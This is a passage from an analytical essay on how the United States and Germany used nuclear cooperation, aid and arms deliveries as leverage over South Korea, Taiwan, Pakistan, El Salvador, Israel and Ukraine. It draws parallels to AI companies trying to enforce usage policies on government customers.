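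The released documents contain much more about the demands on Taiwan than about the penalties. The clearest penalty in them is the loss of American nuclear cooperation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 reinforced it by letting the executive branch suspend nuclear exports to any government that broke its safeguards or its cooperation agreement with the United States.

### Why the threats worked

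Neither government could replace American protection, because China and the Soviet Union backed North Korea and China was Taiwan's main enemy. Lanoszka gives more weight to South Korea's need for energy. Its dependence on imported energy rose from under 10 percent to over 50 percent by the early 1970s, and it planned to meet its needs with nuclear power. The United States supplied most of the enriched uranium on sale outside the communist countries, so defying Washington over one small plant would have put Park's whole plan for nuclear electricity at risk. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist who studies nuclear proliferation, argues more generally that civil nuclear programmes make hidden weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. These effects raise both p and L in the inequality.

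American diplomacy also reduced s, the share of the loss South Korea could recover elsewhere. France was the obvious alternative supplier, and Washington had discreetly asked about its position before threatening anyone. To do the same, an AI company would need its competitors to turn down the same contract, and it has far less influence over them than the United States had over its allies.

The United States made a narrow demand of South Korea. Park could keep his reactors, his army and his hold on power, and the Americans offered to support talks on a shared regional reprocessing plant. Taiwan's case shows the risk of asking for too little. Taiwan's 1976 pledge covered only reprocessing, but its scientists were also working on heavy water, which some reactors need to make plutonium from natural uranium, and later apparently on enrichment. Washington widened its demand after each discovery.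 Even the broadest demand did not threaten Chiang's rule, so it was probably easier to accept than a demand for free elections.

Compliance was also fairly easy to check, partly because Washington objected to the French plant itself, not just to how it might be used. A South Korean official offered to put the plant under international safeguards and open it to American inspectors. Myron Kratzer, a State Department official, replied that the main concern was having a plutonium facility in the country at all. The South Koreans were proposing to keep the plant and promise to use it properly, which is roughly what a government customer does when it accepts an AI company's usage policy. Having no plant was much easier to verify, since inspectors can see whether a building exists. To check that officials are following its policy, an AI company has to know what they do with the model every day,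 which it cannot see on a closed network.

Even so, checking Taiwan's programme took years of repeated inspections, as well as agents inside the institute. Without the agents, Washington might not have learned of the hot cell in time.

Congress made the penalty believable. According to a 1975 State Department cable from the National Security Archive, Representative Rees and Senator Stevenson had agreed to postpone hearings on the Kori 2 loan but were still worried about whether South Korea would keep to the treaty. Park might have doubted that Ford would punish an ally on the front line of the Cold War, but Sneider could tell him that Congress would block the money whatever the president wanted. The broader sanctions laws of the late 1970s extended this threat to other countries. The laws raise q in the inequality by taking part of the decision away from officials who might prefer to forgive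 an ally.

### Threats and reassurance

Scholars disagree about how much the threat to abandon an ally helps to stop its nuclear weapons programme. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969 and argues that security guarantees may not be enough to stop an ally. The protector may also have to threaten to withdraw its protection. By Gerzhoy's count, twelve of twenty-seven American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection. Miller (2016), reviewing the article in *Article Review 50*, explains that under this theory the protector must also promise to stay if the ally complies.

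Lanoszka objects that fear of abandonment often starts a weapons programme, so threatening to abandon the ally could make it want the bomb more. He thinks threatening the ally's economy and technology works better. South Korea's record fits his view quite well. Washington's best-documented threats were economic, Ford kept the troops in place, and the clearest signs of backsliding came when Carter planned to remove them. The record also fits Korda (2018), who argues that relying only on guarantees or only on threats encourages an ally to hedge. Miller points out that Gerzhoy's theory doesn't specify how much reassurance is enough. South Korea's behaviour after 1976 suggests that an ally may need it continually.

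### How often such threats stop a programme

South Korea and Taiwan are unusual. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a debate with Miller about his book *Stopping the Bomb*, Matthew Fuhrmann notes that by the book's count American sanctions stopped only three of 22 weapons programmes already under way, about 14 percent. The selection problem that distorts studies of arms and aid explains much of this low success rate. According to Miller's article *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), governments that depend on the United States have rarely started weapons programmes since the late 1970s because they expect sanctions. The governments that start anyway are those with little to lose from sanctions.

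On this account, Park and Chiang gave way because the threat surprised them. Both began their programmes before the sanctions laws existed and underestimated what the United States would do. Miller's theory implies that a threat against work already in progress succeeds mainly when the target has misjudged how the supplier would act. A government that signs an AI contract after watching an earlier dispute will be less likely to misjudge the company.

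Another participant, Julia Macdonald, identifies a weakness in the evidence. Miller mostly infers what governments believed from what they did, and he agrees that he would have liked more records of their internal decisions. Lanoszka adds that Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so other governments may not have learned much from their treatment.

### Pakistan

Pakistan was harder to stop from the start because it had a strong reason to want a bomb. India, its main rival, had tested a nuclear device in 1974. American sanctions in 1977 and 1978 failed to stop Pakistan's programme. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant too and then backed out, but Pakistan was already working on uranium enrichment, a second route to bomb material.

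The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance. The Carter and Reagan administrations set the nuclear issue aside and gave Pakistan military aid. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents certified this until October 1990, when George H. W. Bush declined, more than a year after the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. The aid stopped, but Pakistan kept its programme and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

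Washington had enough information about Pakistan's programme but no believable threat, because throughout the 1980s it needed Pakistan's cooperation more than it wanted to stop the bomb. The amendment's condition also concerned possession of a bomb, so Pakistan could collect aid while it did most of the work, and the penalty came when there was little left to prevent. The South Korean threat, by contrast, applied to a plant that France had not yet delivered. Pakistan could also turn to China for arms, so losing American aid hurt it less than losing American support would have hurt South Korea or Taiwan.

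In the debate by Saunders and colleagues, the historian Jayita Sarkar argues that exceptions like Pakistan show that American policy was selective in practice. Miller replies that Washington still threatened and used sanctions far more often after 1964 than before. He may be right about the general trend, but Pakistan's leaders only had to judge how Washington would treat their own country, and it treated Pakistan leniently for most of a decade.

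Pakistan is also evidence against supplying first and hoping for influence later. In the same debate, Andrew Coe argues that American inducements failed there because Pakistan expected to receive them whether or not it stopped its nuclear weapons programme. Miller thinks a more valuable offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked, but neither thinks that aid that arrived regardless gave Pakistan a reason to stop.

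## El Salvador: military aid tied to the conduct of the army

In El Salvador, the United States tried to change how an army treated civilians from day to day. That resembles an AI company's attempt to limit how a government may use its model much more than stopping a nuclear plant does.

The Salvadoran army fought the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), an alliance of left-wing guerrilla groups, in a civil war that killed about 75,000 people, many of them civilians, between 1979 and 1992. Soldiers and policemen, often off duty and working for rich landowners, joined death squads that murdered people they took for subversives, including priests, union leaders and peasants. The United States backed the government throughout the war. According to Country Studies' *Relations with the United States*, American aid rose from $264.2 million in fiscal year 1982 to an estimated $557.8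 million in 1987, and economic aid averaged more than twice military aid. Washington also sent 55 military advisers.

### When aid came with conditions

El Salvador is a good case for testing conditions on aid because American policy changed several times within one war. In *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency*, Ladwig (2016) used declassified messages between senior American officials to reconstruct sixteen occasions on which Washington tried to influence the Salvadoran government. He coded each as inducement or conditionality.

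In 1977, before the war, El Salvador's military rulers renounced American aid, and according to Country Studies the Carter administration lost considerable leverage as a result. By 1980 reformist officers had staged a coup, the insurgency was growing, and the new junta was receiving more American economic aid than any other government in the Western Hemisphere. Carter used the aid to push for elections, and Ladwig thinks this worked fairly well. Schwarz (1998) is more critical in *Dirty Hands*, writing that Carter's officials justified military aid by announcing progress on human rights that they knew did not exist, after a year in which the armed forces and allied death squads had killed more than 8,000 civilians.

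Ronald Reagan's officials believed in persuading allies rather than threatening them, so they switched to inducement. But in 1982 and 1983 Congress made military aid depend on the administration certifying, every six months, that El Salvador was making progress on human rights and other matters. Like the later Pressler Amendment on Pakistan, the rule was flawed because the officials who judged compliance also wanted the aid to continue. In 1993 the Secretary of State's Panel on El Salvador, which reviewed the department's conduct, concluded that the rule had led officials to stress good news so heavily that they lost credibility with Congress. On 30 November 1983 Reagan vetoed a bill to extend the conditions (Congressional Research Service, 1983). Within two weeks, however, his vice president went to San Salvador and made threats.

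### Bush's visit and the killings

Death squads became more active towards the end of 1983, and the American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, denounced them in a speech on 25 November. In December Vice President George H. W. Bush told El Salvador's leaders which reforms they had to make to keep receiving aid. Washington also had a list of 20 people it suspected of death-squad activity. According to NZPA-Reuter's *El Salvador plans to exile more death squad officers*, the Salvadoran government decided in early January 1984 to send two officers on the list abroad. The provisional president, Álvaro Magaña, told *Newsweek* that he planned to exile three officers that week. He was sure the Americans were serious, because they had "problems explaining why they are helping a Government like mine".

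Recipients seldom explain their motives this openly. Magaña's reasoning also matches the South Korean case, where pressure inside the United States made the threat believable. The CIA's intelligence assessment *El Salvador* (1985) reports that the high command was likewise willing to accept some American demands because the armed forces badly needed the aid. During 1984 the Treasury Police transferred or discharged about 110 people from its notorious intelligence section, and a jury convicted five National Guardsmen of murdering four American churchwomen in 1980.

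Political killings fell sharply. The CIA relied on the American embassy's counts of confirmed cases, which averaged about 140 a month in 1983 and 63 a month in 1984 (757 for the year). An earlier CIA assessment gives 217 a month for 1982. The 1985 paper also puts the total since January 1981 at just over 10,000, which leaves roughly 5,000 for 1981.

| Year | Average killings a month | Change from the year before |
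|---|---|---|
| 1981 | about 415 | |
| 1982 | 217 | down 48% |
| 1983 | 140 | down 35% |
| 1984 | 63 | down 55% |

The fall in killings after Bush's visit was the steepest, but only slightly. Killings had already almost halved between 1981 and 1982, while Reagan was relying on inducement, although Congress's certification rule also began in 1982. They may have been falling again before Bush arrived. The earlier CIA assessment gives 178 a month for the first half of 1983, so if the whole year averaged 140, the second half averaged about 102. That decline is hard to reconcile with a surge in death-squad activity, unless the squads were killing more people while soldiers and guerrillas killed fewer. The embassy's figures don't separate killings by perpetrator, so they can't show whether this happened.

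The figures are also far too low. Church observers and groups sympathetic to the rebels put the total between 40,000 and 60,000. The embassy argued that their totals were higher partly because they counted dead guerrillas as civilians. A State Department cable reported that changes in the violence were making it harder for the Catholic Church's human rights office to count killings. But nearly everyone, including supporters of the rebels, agreed that killings fell in 1984.

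The CIA credited Bush's visit and several other factors. The army did better on the battlefield from January 1984, which may have made the far right feel less need for terror. Roberto D'Aubuisson, a former intelligence officer whom the CIA linked to death squads, was running for president that spring, and his supporters had reason not to damage his appeal to voters. José Napoleón Duarte, the moderate who beat him, then began to reform the courts and the security forces.

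Peceny and Stanley (2010) point to a grimmer explanation for the fall in killings. The army killed tens of thousands of civilians in 1979 and 1980, before the civil war proper began, and may have crushed a popular uprising before it could form. By 1984 the killers may have had fewer targets left. Killings might also have fallen without Bush's visit, because he went when death squads were unusually active, and surges often subside by themselves.

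The threat best explains the measures against named officers, which Washington could check. In May 1984 the armed forces announced the transfer abroad of three more officers with alleged links to death squads. *El Salvador Recent Command Changes* (1984), a Defense Intelligence Agency cable, presents the transfers as part of an apparent attempt to improve the security forces' image. One of the three had already been sent away in December for the same reason. Another, Lieutenant Colonel Denis Morán, whom the CIA called a reputed death-squad leader, went to a defence college in Washington. Courts meanwhile let officers go, including a lieutenant implicated in the murder of two American labour advisers, who was acquitted in November 1984. American pressure helped Duarte remove him from the active list a month later.

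The National Security Archive obtained two versions of a 1984 CIA memorandum on these measures. The heavily censored version gives the impression that they were working. The fuller version says they had made little progress and were "aimed almost exclusively at placating Washington". Despite the poor results, this is fairly good evidence of leverage, because it means the officers acted to satisfy the Americans. They took steps that the Americans could count, while the death squads' networks stayed largely intact.

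### Why Ladwig thinks conditions work better

In Ladwig's account, the rest of the war followed the same pattern. After Duarte's election, the White House and Congress dropped most of their conditions, reforms halted and political violence gradually returned. Around 1990, the new Bush administration attached conditions again, this time to get the government to negotiate with the FMLN, and the government largely complied.

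In a 2016 Good Authority interview, *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency*, Ladwig explains why aid without conditions does not bring reform. A local government and its patron both want to beat the insurgents, but the reforms the patron wants, such as ending patronage or streamlining the army's chain of command, can threaten the local rulers as much as the insurgents do. A government that already has the aid gains nothing by taking that risk, and goodwill does not make it reciprocate. Conditions put the aid at risk if the government refuses to reform, whereas inducement leaves q in the inequality close to zero.

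If the American president says on television that a government's survival is a vital national interest, that government is unlikely to believe a threat to cut its aid. Some AI companies also stress how much national security depends on their models, and the more they do so, the less their government customers need to fear that they will withdraw them.

Ladwig adds that conditions need clear outcomes, measurable targets and deadlines. In 2011 Congress put conditions on all non-humanitarian aid to Pakistan, but they were so broad that officials could always find some progress to report. Ladwig's later book also covers the Philippines, where Washington relied on conditions, and the early years in Vietnam, where it relied almost entirely on inducements. According to a review from NDU Press (2018), governments in the book almost always complied when aid had conditions and never when Washington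 offered inducements alone.

The sample is small for a claim as strong as "never." Ucko (2017), in *Article Review 69*, agrees with Ladwig's conclusion and even finds it rather obvious, but notes that only three of the sixteen Salvadoran episodes are inducements. He also doubts that the episodes are independent, since a threat that Washington failed to carry out one year would have weakened its next one. Labeling the episodes is difficult too, because late in the war Washington used both methods at once, putting conditions on military aid while economic aid continued. In the Reagan years, Congress usually wanted conditions and the White House resisted them, so Salvadoran leaders had to guess which would prevail.

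The effect of the conditions is also hard to isolate, because Washington usually attached them when abuses had become a scandal at home, and a scandal makes a threat to cut aid more believable whatever the aid's terms. Some of the violence also had local causes. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Bernard Aronson, the State Department's senior official for Latin America, said abuses had been declining until the FMLN began to assassinate officers' relatives in 1989. He was defending the aid and had reason to blame the guerrillas, but if he was even partly right, the lack of conditions explains less of the backsliding.

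A government can also comply with a condition that turns out to be a mistake. In 1984 the American aid agency used conditions to get El Salvador to adopt unpopular austerity measures. Ladwig codes this as a success for conditionality, but Ucko points out that thousands of people protested against the measures and that the economy grew by just 1 percent between 1984 and 1989.

### The Jesuit murders

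On 16 November 1989, during a large guerrilla offensive, soldiers murdered six Jesuit priests, their housekeeper and her daughter in San Salvador. Four days later the House of Representatives voted 215 to 194 against restricting military aid. The Los Angeles Times' *House Supports Bush, Preserves El Salvador Aid* reported that President Bush had urged the House not to weaken a freely elected government.

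Congress cut military aid in 1990, over the administration's objections. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Policy* accuses the State Department and the embassy of withholding evidence that senior Salvadoran and American officers knew in advance of a plot to kill the priests. Human Rights Watch also reports that a witness said FBI agents hinted they would send her back to El Salvador, where she would probably be killed, unless she told the story they wanted. The United States had the means to detect this breach, but some of its own officials hindered the effort.

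The cut had mixed results. In 1991 a jury convicted a colonel and a lieutenant, but an amnesty freed both in 1993. Human Rights Watch found that death-squad killings rose during 1990 and that investigations of major cases kept suffering setbacks. Washington restored the aid in 1991 after the FMLN shot down an American helicopter. Ucko writes that the restored aid emboldened the army to attack the rebels so hard that it endangered the peace talks.

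The government and the FMLN made peace in 1992, but pressure through aid was only one reason. Romero's *¿Por qué George H. W. Bush aceptó una solución negociada al conflicto salvadoreño?* lists four factors that led Bush to accept a negotiated settlement, with the guerrillas' 1989 offensive first. Ucko stresses the end of the Cold War, which left Washington with much less to lose by pressing its ally.

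### Requests to allies in other wars

Barbara Elias's *The Critical Ally* (2013) examines a much larger set of demands, 460 requests that intervening powers made to local partners in the American wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and India's intervention in Sri Lanka. El Salvador isn't included, since the United States never sent a large force there. Her later book, *Why allies rebel*, covers nine interventions.

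Elias's model, in *Why Local Allies Defy or Comply with Requests from Intervening Allies* (2020), starts with whether the ally can do what the intervener asks and whether it wants the same thing. An ally that wants the same thing may still leave the work to the intervener. If their goals differ, the intervener has significant leverage only when it could carry out the policy without the ally, according to a PRIO review of the book. An acute threat from the enemy also makes compliance more likely.

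Washington got officers transferred but not tried, partly because it could not run Salvadoran courts or command Salvadoran patrols, so officers could stall at little risk. An AI company is in the same position when it asks officials to respect a usage policy. It can enforce a limit without their cooperation only by building it into the product, for example by having the model refuse certain requests.

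### Which conditions held, and when

From 1980 the Salvadoran government relied heavily on American aid, so dependence can't explain why it gave in to American pressure in some years and not in others. Its belief that the United States would cut the aid varied much more.

| Period | Dependence | Detection | Belief in the threat | Counter-pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 to late 1983 | High | Good, with serious gaps | Weak | Strong: Washington feared a rebel victory |
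| December 1983 to 1984 | High | Good | Strong | Strong, but Congress might cut aid anyway |
| 1985 to 1989 | High | Good | Weak | Strong: Washington was backing an elected president |
| 1990 to 1992 | High | Poor in the Jesuit case | Mixed | Weaker as the Cold War ended |

Washington could learn a good deal because it had people in the country. Embassy officers investigated killings, and the CIA had sources in the security forces. Chinchilla (2021) argues in *Advising War* that governments send military advisers partly to gather information about a proxy army that they cannot get from a distance, and that advisers can change their counterparts' views through personal ties. Engineers whom an AI company places inside a government agency might play a similar role. Officials in the country still missed things. The State Department's panel criticised the department's failure to establish the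 truth about El Mozote, where soldiers massacred villagers in December 1981.

El Salvador could hurt the United States mainly by losing the war. Schwarz argues that both Carter and Reagan put preventing a rebel victory above human rights, so cutting aid would have endangered Washington's own goal. Even Salvadoran leaders who believed the threat could not always make the army obey. In January 1985 Duarte tried to promote Carlos López Nuila to general. López Nuila was a vice minister of defence who had criticised right-wing violence, and Duarte backed off when rumours of a coup began.

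## Israel: American conditions on how bombs are used

In El Salvador, Washington tied its aid to the army's general conduct. With Israel, the United States has also tried to restrict how the military uses particular weapons, often after delivering them. An AI company whose model runs on a government's closed network has much the same task.

Israel has received more American aid than any other country since the Second World War. The United States pledged $38 billion for fiscal years 2019 to 2028 under a 2016 agreement, and Israel spends most of the military aid it receives on American weapons.

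### The cluster bomb ban of 1982

A 1952 agreement allowed Israel to use American equipment only for purposes such as internal security and "legitimate self-defense". According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*, neither that agreement nor the Arms Export Control Act, the main American law on arms sales, defines these terms. The president or Congress has to decide whether a country has broken its promise. If either formally found a "substantial violation", the country would become ineligible for further American arms, but neither made such a finding against any country between 1976 and 2012.

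Presidents instead told Congress that a violation "may" have occurred, which left them free to choose a smaller penalty or none. The news agency JTA reported in *Israel Apologizes to U.S. for Using Cluster Bombs in Lebanon* that Israel apologised in 1978, and the Carter administration suspended nothing. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, Ronald Reagan held back 16 fighter aircraft for about ten weeks and then delivered them all.

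The cluster bomb ban lasted much longer. In July 1982, during Israel's invasion of Lebanon, the Reagan administration reported that Israel might have used American cluster bombs against civilian targets and stopped new exports. It lifted the ban in November 1988, after receiving assurances that Israel would not use the weapons against civilians.

The ban did little to deprive Israel of cluster weapons. In October 1982, The Christian Science Monitor's *US scholar documents widespread Beirut cluster bombing* reported that Israel still had large stocks and also made its own, which Washington did not control. JTA's *Israel not likely to face sanction for breaching cluster bomb pact* later credited the ban with starting Israeli production. The dates don't support this, because Israel was already making the weapons three months after the ban began, but the ban may have led it to make more.

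In 2006 Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon, mostly in the last three days of its war with the armed group Hezbollah. The munitions left almost a million unexploded bomblets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019). An Israeli embassy spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that not all of Israel's cluster bombs were American or subject to American restrictions. The Bush administration made a preliminary finding that Israel had probably broken its 1988 assurances, which had lasted until this war, but officials expected no penalty.

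### What American officials can see after delivery

The Leahy law bars American aid to a foreign military unit if there is credible information that the unit committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture or unlawful killing. It works best for training courses, where officials can check each unit before it attends. It is harder to apply to bombs, which go to an air force in bulk, and it doesn't take back what a unit already has. In April 2024 the State Department said it had found gross violations by five Israeli units, all before the Gaza war. By August it had cleared all five to receive aid, saying Israel had dealt with the cases.

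The United States uses end-use monitoring to check on weapons after a sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*, the aim is reasonable assurance that recipients are keeping to the terms. Inspectors mostly check that weapons are in the right hands and properly stored. Since 1999, sales agreements have also had to preserve Washington's right to verify credible reports of misuse, but that right is of limited use when the recipient holds the flight logs and target lists. A bomb also sends no data back to its maker, unlike the American cloud services that Israel's military uses.

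A third law, Section 620I of the Foreign Assistance Act, bars military aid to governments that restrict American humanitarian aid. Violations of this law are easier to detect because aid agencies can count aid trucks.

### Assurances and the May 2024 report

Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. Joe Biden's administration sent Israel tens of thousands of tons of munitions and equipment while urging it to protect civilians in Gaza. As the death toll rose, some members of Congress asked for conditions on military aid. In January 2024 the Senate voted 72 to 11 to set aside a resolution that would have required only a report on Israel's human rights practices.

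On 8 February Biden issued National Security Memorandum 20 (NSM-20). It required governments receiving American weapons to give "credible and reliable" written assurances that they would follow international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, and would not arbitrarily block humanitarian aid. It also required the administration to report to Congress on whether they had done as they promised. Israel gave its assurances in March.

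The administration made its firmest statement after an Israeli strike killed seven World Central Kitchen workers on 1 April. Three days later, in a call with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, Biden tied American policy on Gaza to Israel's "immediate action" to protect civilians and aid workers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2025) notes that some analysts heard an implicit threat to slow arms deliveries. Within hours Israel agreed to open the Erez crossing in northern Gaza and to let aid through its port at Ashdod. This is the strongest evidence of American leverage in the episode, though many other governments were also pressing Israel over the killing of foreign aid workers.

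The State Department's *Report to Congress under Section 2 of the National Security Memorandum* (2024) followed on 10 May. The department reasoned that Israel relied so heavily on American weapons that it had probably used some of them in ways that broke humanitarian law or fell short of best practice. But it lacked complete information to verify whether Israel had used American weapons in the particular incidents that critics cited. It accepted Israel's assurances as credible, so deliveries could continue. Just Security's *Key Takeaways from Biden Administration Report on Israeli Use of US Weapons* points out that the department also found no breach of Section 620I.

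FDD (2024), a Washington think tank sympathetic to Israel, stressed that officials could not conclude in the report that Israel was breaking the law, and that they had described Israel's procedures for investigating civilian deaths. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Biden Administration's NSM-20 Finding on Israel* (2024) criticized the findings as too general to trigger any penalty, and Matt Duss of the Center for International Policy called the lack of action a political decision. Duss has the stronger argument, because the president can suspend any delivery without proving a violation, as Reagan did in 1981 and 1982. Biden could therefore have suspended deliveries despite the missing evidence about individual strikes.

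### The bombs paused over Rafah

By then Biden had already held back one shipment. Over a million displaced Palestinians were sheltering in and around Rafah, Gaza's southernmost city, and American officials had urged Israel not to attack the city without a plan to protect them. In early May the administration paused a delivery of 1,800 bombs weighing 2,000 pounds each and 1,700 weighing 500 pounds each. Biden told CNN that Israel would not get American bombs and shells for an assault on population centres.

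Israeli forces seized the Rafah border crossing on 7 May and moved into the city over the following weeks. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, later argued that the operation was more restrained than Israel had originally planned. That may be true, and about a million people left Rafah before the heaviest fighting. But Blinken was defending his own policy, and outsiders cannot measure the difference without seeing the original plan.

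The pause was small next to what the United States had already sent. By late June it had reportedly delivered at least 14,000 of the 2,000-pound bombs since the war began, so the 1,800 it paused were about one in nine of those Israel would otherwise have received. The administration released the 500-pound bombs in July. In August it notified Congress of more than $20 billion in new sales, including up to 50 F-15 fighters. Congress provided $12.5 billion in aid for fiscal year 2024, more than three times the previous year's total.

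The pause still hurt Biden politically. On 16 May the House voted 224 to 187 for a bill to stop the administration from withholding weapons from Israel, though it never became law. Netanyahu publicly criticised the delay in June. He could see that pausing one shipment was hurting Biden at home and that a larger cut would hurt him more.

### The thirty-day letter

On 13 October 2024 Blinken and Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, wrote to their Israeli counterparts with a list of measures for Israel to take in Gaza, such as letting in at least 350 aid trucks a day. They gave Israel 30 days to act and hinted at consequences under American law. The letter was as specific as Ladwig thinks conditions should be.

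Israel took some measurable steps and opened another crossing into Gaza on 12 November, the day the deadline expired. That day, eight aid organisations judged that Israel had failed to meet 15 of the 19 measures they tracked and had partly met the other four. The State Department said it had not found Israel in breach of American law, and arms deliveries continued.

The deadline also fell a week after Donald Trump won the American presidential election, so a friendlier president could have reversed any cut-off within about ten weeks. L in the inequality shrinks when the customer knows that the supplier will soon reverse its decision. A government in a dispute with an AI company can't count on a new chief executive arriving on a fixed date, but it can expect competitors and investors to press the company to settle.

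### The reversals of 2025 and after

Trump released the 2,000-pound bombs within a week of taking office and revoked NSM-20 in February 2025. That month his administration also notified Congress of over $8 billion in arms sales to Israel without waiting for the usual review by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. On 2 March Israel stopped all aid from entering Gaza for about eleven weeks, and on 18 March it resumed large-scale bombing. Ceasefire talks had stalled, so neither decision followed directly from the new arms policy, but no American condition prevented either one.

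Sales have grown since. In March 2026, during the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, the administration used an emergency power to bypass Congress and sell Israel more than 20,000 bombs for around $650 million. In September it proposed a $2.8 billion package that includes 40,000 bombs of 2,000 pounds, about 22 times as many as Biden had paused. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, refused to clear it. *Shaheen holds up $2.8B arms sale to Israel* (Everett and Mueller, 2026) reported that Senator Jeanne Shaheen had been blocking it since July. *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* (ABC News, 2026) says such holds will probably not stop the sale, because the secretary of state can declare an emergency again.

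But opposition in Congress is growing. In November, Democrats also tried to remove provisions for closer weapons cooperation with Israel from the annual defence bill, as Ioanes (2026) reported in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*.

Netanyahu now wants to phase out American military aid and replace it with joint projects. That would weaken some of the legal tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible Changes in U.S. Military Aid to Israel* (2026) explains that the Leahy law, as the executive branch reads it, may not restrict weapons that Israel buys entirely with its own money. Israel would still depend on the United States for some time, because nearly all its fighter aircraft are American and its missile defences rely on American help.

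### Germany's partial halt

Germany supplied 31 percent of Israel's major arms imports between 2021 and 2025, second only to the United States, according to *Arming International Crimes* (2026), a report by ECCHR, a Berlin legal group that campaigns against the exports. On 8 August 2025, after Israel's security cabinet approved a plan to take over Gaza City, Chancellor Friedrich Merz stopped approving exports of equipment that could be used in Gaza. The halt exempted weapons that Germany thought Israel needed against attacks from abroad, Rinke (2025) reported for Reuters.

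Israel began its ground assault on Gaza City in September anyway. The fighting eased with a US-brokered ceasefire on 10 October. Germany lifted the halt on 24 November, saying the resumption depended on the ceasefire and on large-scale aid. That week UN experts reported at least 393 Israeli breaches of the ceasefire.

Forensis' *German Arms Exports to Israel* (2026) compiled the value of German export licences from government reports:

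| Period | Licences for Israel (million euros) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 326.5 |
| 2024 | 163.8 |
| 2025 | 201.6 |
| January to June 2026 | 799.3 |

Much of the increase in 2026 comes from one warship, probably a submarine, which has little to do with Gaza. But Germany also approved €104 million in exports in the third quarter of 2026, more than half the total for all of 2025. ECCHR cites UN figures showing that Israeli attacks killed at least 1,303 people in Gaza in the eleven months after the ceasefire began. Germany had stated a condition for resuming exports but did not enforce it.

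Merz was also under heavy pressure from German voters. He may have wanted little more than to keep German weapons out of a war his government objected to, which a halt can do even when it has no effect on the war.

### Why the pressure failed

Many critics of Biden argue that the United States never seriously applied pressure. In the terms of the inequality, q was close to zero, and Israel's government knew it. Washington paused one shipment in fifteen months of war, accepted assurances that its own officials had reason to doubt, and let its clearest deadline pass. The choice of what to withhold supports this argument:

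| Item | Could Israel do without new American supplies in 2024? | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000-pound bombs | For a time, from thousands already delivered | Paused one shipment |
| 500-pound bombs | For a time | Paused one shipment, released after about two months |
| Missile defences | Not for long under heavy attack | Provided $5.2 billion in extra money |
| Fighter aircraft | It could fly its existing fleet, with American parts | Approved up to 50 more F-15s |

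Washington withheld only what Israel could most easily do without. It had a good reason, since cutting off interceptors would have exposed Israeli civilians to Iranian and Hezbollah missiles. A supplier's strongest threat may therefore be one that would be wrong to carry out, which makes the threat hard to believe. An AI company would face a milder version of this problem if a military used the company's model both for a forbidden purpose and to protect its troops.

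Others think the pressure could not have worked. Israel had large stocks and its own arms industry, and Congress might have overruled a wider cut. After 7 October, its government saw defeating Hamas as a matter of national survival. G would then have exceeded any loss the United States could credibly impose, so a higher q would have changed nothing. The cluster bomb ban is the best evidence for this view, because Washington enforced it for six years and Israel had other supplies. The ban is weaker evidence about aircraft or interceptors, which Israel can't replace as easily.

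One historical case counts against the strongest version of this second argument. In early 1957 President Eisenhower threatened to support sanctions against Israel, and Israel withdrew from the Sinai peninsula, which it had captured from Egypt the previous autumn. But Israel was much weaker then, and Sinai mattered less to it than Gaza did after the Hamas attack.

Israeli records would be the best evidence for deciding between the two explanations. Cabinet minutes from May 2024 could show whether ministers reduced the Rafah operation because they feared losing American weapons, and reports on weapons stocks could show whether commanders were running short. If ministers barely discussed American supplies because they expected Biden to give in, the critics are right about q. If they expected a real cut-off and went ahead anyway, even a firmer threat would probably have failed.

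Satellite images offer a partial test without those records. Because 2,000-pound bombs leave unusually large craters, researchers could compare how often such craters appeared before the pause, during it and after Trump released the shipment. A fall followed by a rise would suggest that supply limited the air force's bombing, although the choice of targets also changed as the war went on. An unchanged rate would mean that the pause was too small to matter, but would not show what a larger one might have done.

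The response to Biden's call in April 2024 suggests that the success of American pressure also depends on what the US demands. Netanyahu lost some support among his far-right coalition partners by opening a crossing, but calling off the Rafah offensive would have meant giving up a central aim of the war. The evidence so far suggests that a firmer American threat would probably have got more aid into Gaza, but there is much less reason to think it would have stopped the offensive.

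## Ukraine: intelligence and satellite service that can be switched off

When Joe Biden held back bombs from Israel in 2024, the Israeli air force could keep using the thousands it already had. Ukraine, fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, relies on American intelligence and satellite service that it cannot stockpile. US agencies tell its army where Russian units are and warn it of missile launches. Some intelligence, such as a list of fuel depots, stays useful for months, but a warning about a ballistic missile aimed at Kyiv is useful for only minutes. The American company SpaceX connects Ukraine's drones and command posts through Starlink, a network of thousands of satellites in low orbit.

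A soldier may own a Starlink terminal, but SpaceX still controls where, when and how the connection works (Averre, 2026, *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*). The customer notices a cut within hours, whereas a pause in arms deliveries can take months to affect the front. The supplier can also restore the service within a day, so the customer benefits quickly from giving in.

### March 2025, day by day

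On 28 February 2025 President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in front of cameras in the Oval Office. Trump wanted the war to end quickly. Zelensky argued that Russia would break a ceasefire unless other countries guaranteed Ukraine's security.

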